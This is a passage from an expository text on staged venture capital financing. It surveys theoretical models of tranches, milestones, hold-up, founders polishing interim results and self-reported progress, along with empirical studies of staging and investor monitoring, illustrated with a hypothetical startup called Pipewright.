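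Under a long-term contract, the investor can take more than it needs in the early periods, while the odds are high, and use the surplus to cover later periods in which it can't recover its $4 million. But every extra period of promised money makes delay more attractive, so the founder needs a larger reward for working now. Suppose the discount rate is 10 percent, so that a dollar one period from now is worth about a tenth less than a dollar today. By the formula in Bergemann and Hege's 1997 paper, a three-period contract has to promise the founder at least $12.3 million, and the project is worth $12.6 million, so the contract is feasible. A fourth full period would raise her minimum to $16.8 million but the project's value to only $14.2 million. The investor could afford three full periods and a smaller payment in the fourth, still far short of seven.

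This calculation assumes that neither side can renegotiate the contract. Staging is then optional, because a founder whose share gives her enough reason to work would spend the money properly even if she received it all on the first day. Bergemann and Hege report that staging becomes the single best arrangement once there are interim signals of progress. Their contract also tends to reduce the founder's share over time, so she gains more from succeeding now than later. They connect this to how founders' stakes shrink from round to round, but this is weak evidence for the model, since founders' percentages shrink whenever a company sells new shares, whether or not it is behind schedule.

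### When watching closely makes things worse

Bergemann and Hege (2001) conclude, surprisingly, that an investor who can see how the founder spends the money does worse than one who can't. They compare relationship financing, in which the investor observes what the founder does, with arm's-length financing, in which the investor sees only whether the project has succeeded. The relationship investor can't prove in court what the founder did, and neither investor can make a binding promise to stop funding the project.

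Suppose the founder diverts the first $4 million and the close investor sees it happen. The investor knows that no search took place, so the belief is still 0.5 and the next payment looks as sound an investment as the first. The investor would refuse it only out of anger. The founder can therefore count on receiving the next payment, and can divert that too. With a discount rate of 10 percent, $4 million a period forever is worth $40 million today. That is more than twice what the whole project is worth, so no share of the payoff could persuade her to stop diverting the money.

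The investor's only defence is to pay more slowly, which makes waiting for the next payment less attractive to the founder. In the model, the investor does this by accepting each request for money only some of the time. As the belief falls towards 0.4, funding becomes very slow.

The arm's-length investor can't see how the founder uses the money, so it keeps to its deadline and can't be talked into starting again. Each payment that brings no success lowers its confidence in the project, whether or not the founder used the money properly. After two payments it thinks the odds are too poor and stops, and a founder who diverted one payment has wasted half her chances. The drawback is that the founder needs some extra reward for what she alone knows. In the calculation above, her share was worth $5.5 million to her but only $4.9 million by the investor's estimate.

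Bergemann and Hege prove that the benefit of the deadline exceeds the cost of this extra reward. Whatever the current belief, an arm's-length investor provides money at least as fast as a close investor. With a discount rate of 10 percent, the close investor pays at full speed under their formulas only while the belief is above 0.67. The example project starts at 0.5, so the close investor pays more slowly from the first day, while the arm's-length investor pays at full speed until the belief reaches 0.4. The formulas assume a continuous flow of money, so they fit an example with separate periods only roughly. Both investors stop at 0.4, which is too early, but the arm's-length investor reaches that point with less delay.

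Funding doesn't always run at full speed either, because a founder with excellent prospects and many payments ahead of her can put off the real work. If the discount rate is 5 percent and the belief starts at 0.8, the arm's-length investor begins at about five sixths of full speed and reaches full speed only when the belief has fallen to 0.67.

The result depends on an investor who can watch but can't do much about what it sees. In their 1997 paper, Bergemann and Hege found that monitoring and occasionally replacing the founder allow a project to receive money for longer. Venture funds often have such powers through their board seats, so the argument for keeping a distance seems stronger for a funder that can't replace the people it pays. The result also depends on the project being open-ended, and Bergemann and Hege note that the advantage of arm's-length funding disappears if the project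 has a short enough fixed deadline. They don't explain why a distant investor wouldn't start to look more closely, except to suggest that it may lack the staff or expertise. In the abstract of the published article, Hege and Bergemann (2005) describe a trade-off between the two kinds of funding and don't say that one is always better.

### Stopping too late and stopping too early

In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a bank keeps funding projects that nobody should have started, while the investor in Bergemann and Hege's model abandons projects still worth funding. Both act rationally, and the founder wants to continue in both models. The predictions differ mainly because the earlier payments bought different things.

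In the bank's case, the first million brought the project halfway to completion, so a second million now buys a finished product that originally cost two million. The more a funder has already spent on a project like this, the more attractive it becomes to finish. In the drug search, a failed period leaves nothing to build on. The next period costs the same $4 million and has a lower chance of success, so past spending makes continuing less attractive.

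The bank can collect the entire return on a finished poor project because the founder gains enough from completing it to work without a share. The founder in the search, by contrast, must receive a share large enough to outweigh the money she could divert. That share reduces the investor's return, so the investor stops funding the search while it is still worth more than it costs.

"Too late" and "too early" are also judged from different moments in the two models. The bank is right to make the second payment when the time comes, and the harm comes from founders who knew beforehand that it would. The investor in the search is wrong to stop funding even at the time of the decision, because the total value of the next period would justify continuing, but the investor can't collect enough of that value to cover its costs.

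Pipewright could run into either problem. If another $1 million would turn its flawed sensor into a product that sells for $1.5 million to utilities with metal pipes, the investors will probably pay, even if they regret the first $6 million. If the company instead needs a new way to detect leaks in plastic pipe, and each attempt costs another $1 million without any certainty that such a method exists, the investors may give up while the next attempt is still worth making.

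## How release conditions are written, tested and gamed

Investors and founders can settle part of the decision about whether to keep funding a project before either side knows how it will go. Pipewright's first fund did this for the $2 million that depended on a utility's signature, but left the decision about the second round open.

### Leaving the next payment open or fixing it now

The investor and the founders fix a tranche's price at the start, so either side can end up with a bad deal that a new round, priced later, would avoid. Pipewright's fund agreed to buy its last 2 million shares at $1 each. If the utility's signature makes the shares worth $1.50, the fund gets a bargain, because a new investor would get only 1.33 million shares for $2 million. If the stock market has collapsed and new investors would pay only 60 cents, the fund still owes $1 a share.

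Founders want tranches mainly because of the power their current fund has when cash runs low. Other investors usually decline to invest if the current fund does, so the fund could offer 60 cents for shares worth $1.50 and expect the founders to accept. Economists call this hold-up. Founders who foresee it have less reason to work for a good result, since the fund will take much of the gain. *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts* (Bienz and Hirsch, 2005) describes a remedy from an earlier model by Georg Nöldeke and Klaus Schmidt. The founder chooses whether to work towards a milestone, and the investor must pay the agreed sum if she reaches it.

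The founders lose flexibility in return. *Milestone Based Investing*, a venture investor's post on the blog AVC, calls it "nutty" to fix an early-stage company's key goals in a contract, because the best founders change their plans as they learn about the market. The investor prefers smaller, more frequent rounds, each priced separately. A reader replied that raising money is a full-time job for a chief executive, so frequent rounds take time away from building the product.

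A tranche also needs a condition that outsiders can check. Repullo and Suarez (2003), in *Venture Capital Finance*, find that if a court can verify the facts that matter to the decision to continue, the best contract lists in advance the cases in which the project continues, and in all of them gives the investor the same share of the payoff if the project succeeds. If a court can't verify those facts, the two sides sign a contract for the first stage and renegotiate it later.

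Charles Cuny and Eli Talmor compared tranches with new rounds in a 2004 working paper. According to Bienz and Hirsch's summary, one of their arguments favours tranches. A single contract covers several possible futures, so its terms have to be fair only on average, whereas the terms of a new round have to be fair in the company's actual situation. The looser requirement helps people who disagree about the company's prospects.

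Suppose Pipewright's founders think a utility is 90 percent likely to sign, and the fund thinks 50 percent. The contract could promise the founders 500,000 extra shares if a utility signs, which would then be worth $750,000. The founders value this promise at $675,000, while the fund expects it to cost $375,000. If the founders give up $500,000 elsewhere in the deal in exchange, both sides believe they have gained. They have to make this trade before a utility signs, because it depends on their disagreement about whether one will.

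Cuny and Talmor's other argument favours rounds. An investor who promises all the money at the start wants a larger share of the company, which leaves the founders with less reason to work. If one fund had promised Pipewright the whole $20 million at the angels' price of 50 cents a share, it would have received 40 million shares, and the founders would own 17 percent of the company instead of 36. Bienz and Hirsch point out that this applies only when the investor buys ordinary equity and its stake is fixed at the start. A contract can avoid the problem by setting a higher price for later tranches.

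*Multilateral Contracting in Stage Financing* (Fulghieri, Hu and Varas, 2025) explains the choice between milestone and round financing by the supply of expert investors. In their model, a founder can get cheap money from passive investors, but she also needs active investors to monitor her and screen the project, which is costly. With milestone financing, one active investor does both jobs. With round financing, the founder divides the jobs among several active investors. Rounds are better when informed capital, the money of investors who can do this work, is scarce. Rounds also bring in an investor with no earlier losses to recover, which helps against the soft budget constraint.

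### What German and American contracts contain

Bienz and Hirsch studied the contracts of German startups. KfW, a large German promotional bank, supported many of the country's venture funds and required them to submit their deal documents. The researchers drew a random sample from these files, covering 464 rounds at 290 companies between 1991 and 2004.

They counted a round as using milestones if at least 20 percent of the money depended on results named in advance. They counted it as part of round financing if another round followed, or if the investor's papers showed that the money would not last until the company broke even. The second rule may overstate the use of round financing, because some companies probably came back for money that nobody had expected them to need.

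| | Before 1998 | 1998–2000 | After 2000 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors staged the money | 72% | 66% | 76% | 70% |
| *Of the staged cases:* | | | | |
| Rounds only | 86% | 59% | 47% | 59% |
| Rounds and milestones together | 7% | 25% | 29% | 24% |
| Milestones only | 7% | 16% | 24% | 17% |

Staging became slightly less common during the technology boom of 1998 to 2000, perhaps because investors had so much money and so few companies to fund that founders could refuse staged funding. The use of milestones changed much more. Investors who staged their money used them in about one case in seven before 1998 and in more than half after 2000, though the pre-1998 figure is based on only 44 staged cases.

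Bienz and Hirsch sort the milestones into product milestones (such as a finished prototype or a successful test), financial milestones (such as a minimum level of sales), and company-specific milestones (such as hiring a certain kind of manager). Some contracts combined several kinds. Product milestones were most common at companies just starting development, and financial milestones were most common at companies that already had customers willing to vouch for them.

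Young companies without revenue were the most likely to receive money in stages, as one would expect if staging protects investors against uncertainty. But contracts that relied on milestones alone were more common at companies that already had a finished product and sales. Bienz and Hirsch argue that only these companies could foresee enough of their development to name a milestone for every remaining payment. Companies at the start of product development more often combined milestones for the next few steps with a new financing round after that. Pipewright's financing follows this pattern.

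Founders with other sources of money were less likely to have milestone-only contracts. A company counted as having another source if a bank, an angel or another fund had financed it earlier, or if several funds were investing together. This fits the hold-up argument, since a founder who can turn to someone else needs a binding promise less. But the evidence is fragile, because hardly any of these results remained significant when the researchers stopped counting joint investment as another source.

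The data did not support Cuny and Talmor's argument against tranches for large investments. Contrary to their prediction, companies with milestone-only contracts had larger expected funding needs than the others, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other sources of money. The researchers estimated funding needs crudely, by comparing each company's balance sheet with the average for companies in its industry that were about to list on the German stock market.

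American investors seem to have used milestones less than German investors. Kaplan and Stromberg found conditional funding in 14.6 percent of all rounds in their American sample and 20.4 percent of first rounds. Bienz and Hirsch found milestones in about 28 percent of all rounds in their German sample, even though they didn't count small conditional payments. The samples cover different years, and the German figure rose over time, so national habits may explain only part of the gap.

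The most common conditions in the American contracts were actions, such as hiring a chief executive, starting to build a new facility or getting the board to approve a business plan. They appeared in 8.9 percent of rounds, compared with 4.2 percent for financial results and 3.3 percent for other results, such as a completed clinical trial or an approved patent. A company can usually hire an executive if it tries, so the investor learns little from the hire about whether the product will work. But the condition does make the founders take a step the investor considers necessary before they get more money. In two rounds, investors paid only 5 percent of the money at signing and made the rest conditional.

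### A tranche clause from definition to near miss

The National Venture Capital Association, the American industry's trade body, publishes model contracts that lawyers adapt for their clients. In October 2025 it added terms for tranches to its model stock purchase agreement, the contract under which investors buy shares. The model agreement offers sample definitions, procedures for certifying a milestone and remedies for missing one. *Milestone Money* (Kapen, 2025), a lawyer's guide to the change, describes tranches as long established in the life sciences and increasingly common in software and consumer startups.

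Pipewright's clause might require the fund to buy 2 million more shares at $1 each if, by the end of the ninth month, the company has signed a contract with a water utility for a trial of at least six months at a fee of at least $50,000.

Without the minimum length and fee, founders who need $2 million could persuade a friendly utility to sign a one-week contract for $1. Kapen's example of a vague milestone is "$2M ARR (annual recurring revenue) by Q2 2026". Suppose a company billed $500,000 in its best quarter and $1.2 million over the whole year, and has collected $900,000 of that. It has reached $2 million if the contract lets it multiply one quarter by four, but is far short if the contract counts the year's billings or the cash collected. Some of the contracts Kaplan and Stromberg read guarded against hollow successes. One gave the founder stock options once a set number of customers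 had bought the product and given positive feedback.

The contract must also specify who decides whether the company has met the milestone. Investors often want the right to approve it themselves, to their "reasonable satisfaction". Founders resist, because they could do everything required and still not be paid. According to Kapen, the model agreement suggests certification by the board or by an independent third party. But if investors control the board, its certification could amount to their own approval. Kaplan and Stromberg found that investors with a majority of the votes and board seats were also more likely to make money conditional on milestones.

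The deadline matters because the company is spending money while it works towards the milestone. Pipewright's first $3 million lasts twelve months. The contract might set the deadline at the end of the ninth month and allow a 60-day cure period, in which a company that has missed the deadline can still qualify. The founders would then have until the end of the eleventh month, leaving one month to settle any dispute about the contract with the utility before the money runs out. If the deadline were at the end of the twelfth month, the cure period would begin just as the company ran out of money. Kapen warns that milestones which ignore outside delays can leave an otherwise healthy company without cash.

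A company may meet its milestone and still not receive the money. When investors buy shares, the company makes formal statements of fact, called representations and warranties, for example that it owns its patents and faces no lawsuits. If the contract requires the company to repeat all of them before each payment, a minor lawsuit could allow a reluctant investor to refuse to pay. Kapen considers it more balanced to repeat only the fundamental ones, such as those about who owns the shares and the intellectual property. Investors may also ask for conditions that apply between payments, such as frequent reports and limits on large transactions.

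Suppose that at the end of the cure period a utility has agreed to a trial but will pay only $30,000. Under a strict contract, the fund owes nothing. The model agreement includes sample alternatives, under which the fund pays part of the money, extends the deadline or renegotiates for a set period. Some contracts also let the investor pay the full tranche at the original price if the company comes close enough.

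These alternatives favour different sides. If the fund may choose whether to pay at the old price, it will pay when the shares are worth more than $1 and refuse when they are worth less. Renegotiation turns the tranche into a new round, held when the company has a month of cash left, a position the founders wanted the tranche to prevent. A fixed rule for partial payment protects the founders better. For example, the contract could require the fund to pay $1 million for a trial with a fee between $25,000 and $50,000.

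### Why founders polish results, and how conversion can deter them

Founders want to meet a release condition however carefully it is defined. Cornelli and Yosha (2003) argue in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* that staging itself encourages window dressing, which means improving an interim result without improving the project. The investor can abandon the project after a bad result, so the founder gains by making short-term results look better than they are.

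One proposed remedy for founders polishing their results is a security that the investor can convert into a large part of the company's shares. Polished results make the investor less likely to close the company, but also more likely to convert, which reduces the founder's share of any success. With the right conversion terms, the founder is better off not polishing the results.

In an invented example, a fund has lent a company $10 million. After an interim result, the fund can close the company and sell its assets for $15 million, or let it continue. If it continues, the company will end up worth $40 million or nothing. The chance of $40 million is 75 percent if the result is truly good and 20 percent if it is bad. After a bad result, continuing is worth $8 million on average, so the fund should close the company. But the founders can make a bad result look good at no cost.

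Under the first contract, the fund holds its loan and a third of the shares. Under the second, it owns no shares but can exchange the loan for half of them. If the company succeeds, the fund receives $20 million under either contract. After a result that looks good, the fund continues under either contract, but under the second it also converts the loan into shares.

| After a bad result | Loan plus a third of the shares | Loan convertible into half the shares |
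|---|---|---|
| Founders reveal it and the fund closes the company | Founders get $3.3 million | Founders get $5 million |
| Founders hide it and the fund continues | Founders get $4 million on average | Founders get $4 million on average |

When the company closes, the fund first takes back its $10 million, which leaves $5 million. Under the first contract, the fund also takes a third of the remainder, as it would after a success. This reduces the founders' gains from honesty and deceit by the same proportion, so they still prefer the gamble. Under the second contract, the fund takes shares only if the result looks good. Founders who hide a bad result then give up half of any success, while those who reveal it keep the whole $5 million.

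The deterrent in this example works only because the founders get something when the company closes. If the assets sold for $10 million or less, the fund would take all the proceeds, and the founders would lose nothing by hiding the bad result under either contract. Salaries and other private benefits worth more than $1 million would also make hiding it the better choice for them. Pipewright's assets sold for far less than its investors had put in, so these conversion terms would not have deterred its founders from hiding a bad result.

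Nearly all American venture contracts include a convertible security. This fits Cornelli and Yosha's theory that such securities deter founders from polishing interim results, but investors may have other reasons for using them. Kaplan and Stromberg found that 95 percent of rounds had a clause forcing investors to convert when the company listed on the stock market, typically at a share price at least three times what they had paid. A listing comes after the interim results, so conversion at that point may deter polishing less than conversion at the interim date would.

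Founders can also game a milestone without misrepresenting anything. If the next payment depends on the number of customers, a founder may put all her effort into sales and neglect flaws in the product. Kaplan and Stromberg use theories of this problem to explain why contracts in volatile, research-heavy industries tied founders' shares less to explicit targets and more to time spent at the company, an arrangement called time vesting. Because the board can dismiss a founder, time vesting depends on the board's overall judgment of her work, which is harder to game than a single number.

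### Progress that only the founder can see

A foundation or public agency that pays for research usually receives no shares, so it has nothing to convert. It can still look for a way to leave researchers worse off if they falsely claim progress. The simplest option is an outside inspection, if someone is able to check the work. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) studies the harder case, where the funder must rely on the researcher's own reports.

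In Green and Taylor's model, a project needs two breakthroughs. Everyone can see the second, which completes the project, but only the researcher knows whether she has made the first, so she can misreport it. She can also divert the funder's money to her own use. As evidence that misreporting is common, Green and Taylor cite a 2006 survey in which 86 percent of software practitioners said they had encountered false reports, most often in cost or time estimates and in reports on a project's status.

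For a project that needs only one breakthrough, the best contract has a fixed deadline and a reward that depends on when the researcher finishes. This contract fails when the project needs two, because a researcher who still lacks the first as the deadline approaches has little chance of making both in time, so she gives up and diverts the money. The funder would like to stop paying anyone who has made no progress by a certain date, but if it announces that date, researchers will claim progress they haven't made.

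In Green and Taylor's solution, the funder guarantees the money until a soft deadline, then asks the researcher whether she has made the first breakthrough. If she says yes, she gets a fairly short, final deadline for the second. If she says no, she goes on probation, during which the funder keeps paying but may stop at any moment, with a constant probability. If she reports the first breakthrough during probation, she gets as much time to finish as if she had reported it at the soft deadline.

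Suppose a project needs two breakthroughs, each taking six months on average, and a researcher who reports the first gets six months to finish. If her report is true, she has a 63 percent chance of making the second in time. If she lied, she still needs both, and her chance is only 26 percent.

Telling the truth has to leave her better off than lying. If the funder announced that it would stop paying everyone who reported no progress, she would have no chance of finishing if she told the truth, so she would lie. Suppose instead that the funder sets the odds of termination so that a probation without progress lasts a year on average. She then has a two-thirds chance of making the first breakthrough before the funder stops, and a 42 percent chance of completing the project. If she cares only about finishing, she will tell the truth. In the full model she also weighs the money she could divert,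 and the funder sets the reward and the risk of termination to account for it.

The short final deadline therefore works similarly to Cornelli and Yosha's conversion option. It attaches a consequence to good news that does little harm if the news is true and a lot if it is false.

Green and Taylor also find that the funder gains by making reports slightly burdensome for the researcher, for instance by requiring paperwork. The funder also benefits if the first stage is moderately harder than the second, which suggests putting the milestone somewhat past the middle of the work. The funder is worse off if the researcher is kept from knowing her own progress.

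They know of no funder that openly ends projects at random, but they see a resemblance in public agencies' vague warnings about late progress reports. A 60-day cure period differs because it only moves a fixed deadline. This does little harm when the milestone is a signed contract that anyone can read. But when the funder has only the researcher's word, the researcher has as much reason to lie on the last day of the cure period as on the original date.

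The model assumes that both sides know the project is sound, so a long silence means only that the researcher has been unlucky or idle. In a model like Bergemann and Hege's, where the project may be bad, silence also makes success look less likely, which gives the funder more reason to stop.

Random termination is also difficult to carry out. *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) studies a contractor who can hide idleness by inventing setbacks or delaying reports of real ones. The best contract again has a soft deadline, with a bonus for finishing early. When a setback comes late in the project, the sponsor chooses at random between cancelling it and granting the shortest extension that could work. Because the sponsor may grant extensions repeatedly, a project can run far over schedule and still be cancelled. In an earlier draft of the paper, a sponsor who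 can't commit to choosing at random gives the contractor more time.

The reporting terms also depend on who proposes them, which in Green and Taylor's model is the funder. Senkov (2022), in *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade*, considers a startup that controls all information about its two-stage project and can commit to a reporting schedule before the investor pays anything. The startup wants the funding to last as long as possible. If the project looks attractive, the startup promises to report only when the whole product is finished. If the project looks too weak to attract money on those terms, the startup also promises to tell the investor on a fixed date if the first stage is unfinished, and sets that date as late as the investor will accept.

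Senkov's example is quantum computing, where investors are eager and few outsiders can judge the laboratory work. A startup in a strong position would promise a finished computer by a certain year and say nothing about a prototype. If he is right, the companies that offer interim milestones are the ones that couldn't raise money otherwise, and investors may have the least information about the companies they find most exciting. The contracts Bienz and Hirsch studied weakly support his view, since founders with other sources of money were less likely to rely on milestones alone.

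### Contracts that can end halfway

In *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design*, Zhang and Fang (2026) study what an employer gains by acting on an interim result it can observe directly. They compare an ordinary contract, which pays only for the final outcome, with a pay-halfway contract, which also pays for a good interim result, and a terminate-halfway contract, which ends the project after a bad one.

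In one of their examples, with amounts stated in dollars here, a finished job is worth $10,000 to an employer. The worker can prepare properly, which takes $8,000 worth of effort and gives her a 99 percent chance of a good interim review, after which success is certain. If she doesn't prepare, the review goes badly. She can then put in $4,000 worth of effort to rescue the job, which works 60 percent of the time, or do nothing and succeed 10 percent of the time.

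If the employer pays only for success, it would have to offer over $10,200 to make her prepare, because the cheaper rescue is always available. That is more than the job is worth. The employer does best by paying $8,000 for success and letting her skip the preparation and attempt the rescue, which earns it $1,200 on average. If the contract ends after a bad review, she can no longer count on the rescue. The employer then needs to offer only $8,200 to make her prepare, and it earns about $1,800.

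Ending the project isn't always the best use of an interim result. In another of their examples, a teacher values a finished program at $500. Working from the start costs the student $180 and gives her a 90 percent chance of passing a midterm presentation, which she always fails if she did no early work. If she passes, she is certain to finish. If she fails, she still has a 10 percent chance of finishing without further effort, whether or not she worked early.

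| Contract | Teacher's average gain |
|---|---|
| $222 for finishing | $253 |
| $200 for finishing, with the project ended after a failed presentation | $270 |
| $200 for passing the presentation | $275 |

Paying for the presentation does slightly better than ending the project, because the teacher keeps the small chance that a failed project succeeds anyway. (Zhang and Fang illustrate the pay-halfway contract with slightly different payments, which earn the teacher $266.)

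In general, whether either contract helps depends on what the interim result reveals. If it gives the employer no information beyond what the final outcome will show, neither ending bad projects nor paying for good interim results is better than paying for the outcome alone. If it reflects luck, and so reveals the project's prospects but not how hard the worker tried, ending bad projects can help, but paying for good interim results adds nothing. If it reveals what the worker did, either contract can help. A utility's signature probably reflects both luck and effort, so Pipewright's fund could have reason to stop funding the project when no utility signs, even if it doesn't blame the founders.

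Zhang and Fang assume that the employer will end the project whenever the contract says so. In the first example, however, the employer would earn $1,080 on average by letting the worker attempt the rescue after a bad review, and nothing by ending the project. A worker who expects the employer to let the project continue gains about $920 by skipping the preparation and only about $130 by doing it, so she skips it. The employer then earns $1,080, less than the $1,200 it could have earned from an ordinary contract with no right to stop.

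## What data on funded companies show about staging

If staging protects investors against founders who hide bad news, investors should pay in smaller steps where founders can hide more. Gompers tested this prediction in 1995 on his random sample of 794 venture-backed firms.

### Where investors pay in smaller steps

Gompers examined the size of each financing round, the time until the next one, and the number of rounds each company received. He treated each round as a point at which the investor gathers information and can stop funding the company, so short gaps between rounds count as frequent monitoring. He expected investors to monitor more often when three features of a company made its founders harder to control.

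| Feature of the company | Why it makes founders harder to control | How Gompers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Few tangible assets | Investors recover little if they close the company | Tangible assets as a share of all assets |
| Value that depends on future growth | Founders have more freedom to choose projects that suit themselves | Market value of firms compared with the book value of their assets |
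| Specialised assets | Nobody else would pay much for them | Spending on research and development |

The data supported all three predictions. Investors reassessed companies more often in industries with fewer tangible assets, higher market values relative to book values, and more research. They also concentrated their money in early-stage and high-technology companies, where founders know much more than investors do.

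The ratios are averages for whole industries, partly because a young private company has no market price. Pipewright would get its industry's averages even if it owned a valuable factory.

The pattern has another possible explanation. In Neher's model, described earlier, investors pay in small steps because the assets bought so far are their only security for the next payment. A company with few tangible assets offers little security, whether or not its founders are hiding anything.

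Gompers concludes that venture investors keep the option to drop companies that are unlikely to go public. But the gaps between rounds show how often investors could have stopped funding a company, and little about how often they did. An investor who reviewed a company every nine months and always funded it would leave the same short gaps as one who was ready to refuse.

Researchers often study the gaps between rounds with duration models, which estimate how long an event takes to happen, but these models don't solve this problem. Tennert, Lambert and Burghof (2018), in *Moral Hazard in High-Risk Environments*, applied one to 3,639 financing events at European companies between 2003 and 2010, and followed each for up to five years. If no further round came, they recorded only that the company had raised nothing more by the time it listed, was bought or went bankrupt, or by the end of the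 five years. A company that its investors abandoned is therefore counted in much the same way as one that went public at a large profit.

### Other reasons for a short gap

An investor may also time a payment according to events outside the company. In Tennert and colleagues' model, the investor can delay the next payment to see whether the market for the product collapses. If the payment is K and the market survives with probability p, an investor who waits until the outcome is known saves (1 − p)K on average. For a $14 million payment and a 20 percent risk of collapse, the average saving is $2.8 million.

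A capable founder who is kept waiting wants a larger share of the company, because they could be earning money elsewhere. Under the model's assumptions, this extra share grows steadily with time, while the investor learns quickly at first and then more slowly. A quarter of the full wait therefore brings half the saving.

Suppose waiting a full year would cost the investor $2 million in extra shares for the founder. The investor does best to wait about six months, which saves nearly $2 million and costs about $1 million. Waiting the whole year would gain the investor only $800,000. If the founder had better offers, the investor would pay sooner.

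Tennert and colleagues report this trade-off in their European data as well as in the model. To measure how much a company depends on its founder's skills, they use the market-to-book ratios and the share of intangible assets at similar listed firms. Gompers used nearly the same ratios to measure how easily founders can take advantage of investors. So investors who pay at short intervals in these industries may be monitoring founders or trying to retain founders who have other options.

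Lauterbach, Hass and Schweizer (2014), in *The impact of fund inflows on staging and investment behaviour*, found that when more capital flows into funds, managers stage their investments more, pay more per round and spend the money faster. These changes did not seem to reflect any expectation of better results. Some of the variation in staging therefore comes from how much money funds receive, rather than from changes in the companies.

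### Why counting rounds proves nothing

Comparing companies that received many rounds of funding with companies that received few would be misleading. Suppose investors back 100 companies that each need three payments of $1 million. Ten will list on the stock market if they receive all three, and the other 90 will fail whatever anyone does. The investors can't pick out the ten at the start, but they recognise 50 of the failures after the first payment and another 25 after the second.

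| Rounds received | Companies | Companies that list | Share that list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Two | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Three | 25 | 10 | 40% |

The companies with three rounds did far better than the rest, but the number of rounds did not affect any company's prospects. The same ten would have listed if every company had received its $3 million on the first day. This selection problem arises because companies receive more rounds partly as a result of doing well.

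The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because a strong company may go public after two large rounds while a weak one that keeps missing its targets survives on a series of small ones.

Staging still saved the investors in this example $125 million, because they spent $175 million instead of $300 million and had the same ten successes. A researcher who looked only at how many companies listed would miss that gain, which is money not spent on failures. Studies of success rates can test whether staging makes founders work harder or gets them better advice, but researchers need to look at investors' returns to test the value of the option to abandon a project.

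Selection strongly affects other comparisons in venture capital. Companies backed by experienced investors are more likely to go public, for instance, partly because those investors get to choose better companies. Morten Sorensen's *How Smart Is Smart Money?* (2007) separated this sorting from the investors' own influence by using the fact that an investor's choice depends on who else is in the market. A company of a given quality may get an experienced investor when it has few strong rivals, and a less experienced one when it has many. Sorensen found that both effects were real, but that sorting explained almost twice as much of the difference in how often companies went public as the investors' influence did.

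### Investors who are far away

Tian (2011), in *The causes and consequences of venture capital stage financing*, uses the distance between investor and company to address the selection problem. An investor who has to fly to a company will visit less often than one across town, and so has more reason to rely on staging, which makes the founders come back for money.

Tian found that investors located farther from a company fund it in more rounds, with less time between rounds and less money in each. He also tested whether investors stage less when a company belongs to a close-knit community, where concern for their local reputation might restrain founders, and found no difference.

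Tian also found that companies financed in more rounds were more likely to go public, had better operating performance in the year they listed and were more likely to survive afterwards, but only when the investor was far away. If the link arose only because successful companies collect more rounds, we would expect it among companies close to their investors too. The result therefore suggests that staging itself has some effect, as a substitute for visits.

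The evidence isn't conclusive, because selection could work differently when investors are far from the companies they fund. A distant investor may depend on each round to separate strong companies from weak ones, while a nearby investor can tell them apart at any time. Tian reports that his findings hold when he uses instrumental variables, a technique based on differences in staging caused by something unrelated to a company's quality.

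### What happened when visits became easier

Distance can affect which companies an investor chooses, because it is set before the investment. *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, 2016) avoids this problem by studying changes in travel time after the investment. Airlines open new routes for their own reasons, and some happen to connect an investor with a company it has already funded.

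One of their examples is Anesta, a drug company in Salt Lake City backed by Flagship Ventures of Cambridge, Massachusetts. The fastest flight from Boston went through Chicago until 1988, when Delta Airlines introduced a direct flight. The researchers compare Anesta's patents before and after the change with those of companies whose investors gained no new route. They also control for anything that affected all companies in Salt Lake City, or all investors around Boston, in a given year, because a local boom could produce both a new flight and more patents.

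The study covers 22,986 American companies between 1977 and 2006. New routes shortened the round trip for 1,131 pairs of companies and lead investors, by about two hours on average. The lead investor is mainly responsible for overseeing the company. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis for routes that connected companies with their other investors, who are usually more passive.

| Outcome | New route to the lead investor | New route to another investor |
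|---|---|---|
| Patents applied for per year | +3.1% | −1% (not significant) |
| Citations per patent | +5.8% | −2% (not significant) |
| Chance of listing in a given year | +1.0 point | +0.8 points (not significant) |
| Chance of listing, or of a sale for over $25 million, in a given year | +1.4 points | +1.4 points (not significant) |

The effect on patents and citations appeared only for lead investors, as expected if oversight was the cause. It became clear one to two years after the new flight began, and there was no sign of a trend in the year before. The gain was small in absolute terms because companies in these pairs applied for an average of only 0.28 patents a year.

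The check is less convincing for listings and sales. Bernstein and colleagues describe the estimates for other investors as close to zero, but the combined effect on listings and sales is about as large for these investors as for lead investors. It is not statistically significant because the estimate is less precise. The effects on listings and sales for lead investors also became marginally insignificant when the researchers controlled for local booms in particular industries.

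Other checks support the main result. About 15 percent of the new routes came from airline mergers or new hubs, which no startup could have influenced, and the estimated effects of these routes were, if anything, larger. The effects disappeared when the researchers replaced each company's real investor with a randomly chosen one in Boston, New York or the San Francisco area.

Bernstein and colleagues couldn't observe the visits, so they surveyed 2,109 graduates of their own universities who had worked in venture capital. Of the 306 who replied, 86 percent agreed that direct flights lead investors to spend more time at companies. Similar shares agreed that the flights help investors give advice (83 percent) and understand a company's problems (80 percent). The companies may therefore have improved because they got more help, and not because the founders felt watched.

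The flight study isolates the effect of an investor's attention and doesn't examine how the money was divided, so it provides only limited evidence about staging. Together with Tian's results, it suggests that investors can learn some of the same things by visiting a company as by making its founders ask for more money. A nearby investor could then use longer stages without losing much oversight. But visits alone don't give an investor the right to withhold the remaining money from a failing company.

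Closer oversight also has costs. A rough calculation by Bernstein and colleagues suggests that, before the flights existed, the gains from extra involvement would not have covered the cost of measures such as hiring more partners.

### Early rounds and late rounds

Investors' returns include the money saved by stopping, so they are a better test of the abandonment option than stock market listings or patents. Earlier studies disagreed about whether staging raises or lowers returns. *The bright and dark side of staging* (Krohmer, Lauterbach and Calanog, 2009) argues that the effect depends on when investors use staging. Its data come from private equity funds, which buy stakes in unlisted companies.

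They found that staging near the beginning of an investment raised returns. This makes sense if investors know least about a company then, because what they learn at each stage is most likely to change their minds. Bernstein and colleagues found a similar pattern for investors' attention. The effect of a new flight on patents was about 4.5 times as large for early-stage companies as for later ones.

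Krohmer and colleagues found that returns were lower when funds staged their payments shortly before deciding how to exit, but they describe this only as an association. Late staging may have caused some of the losses, if funds kept making small payments to companies they should have closed. Or the companies may already have been in trouble, unable to find a buyer and in need of more cash while they looked.

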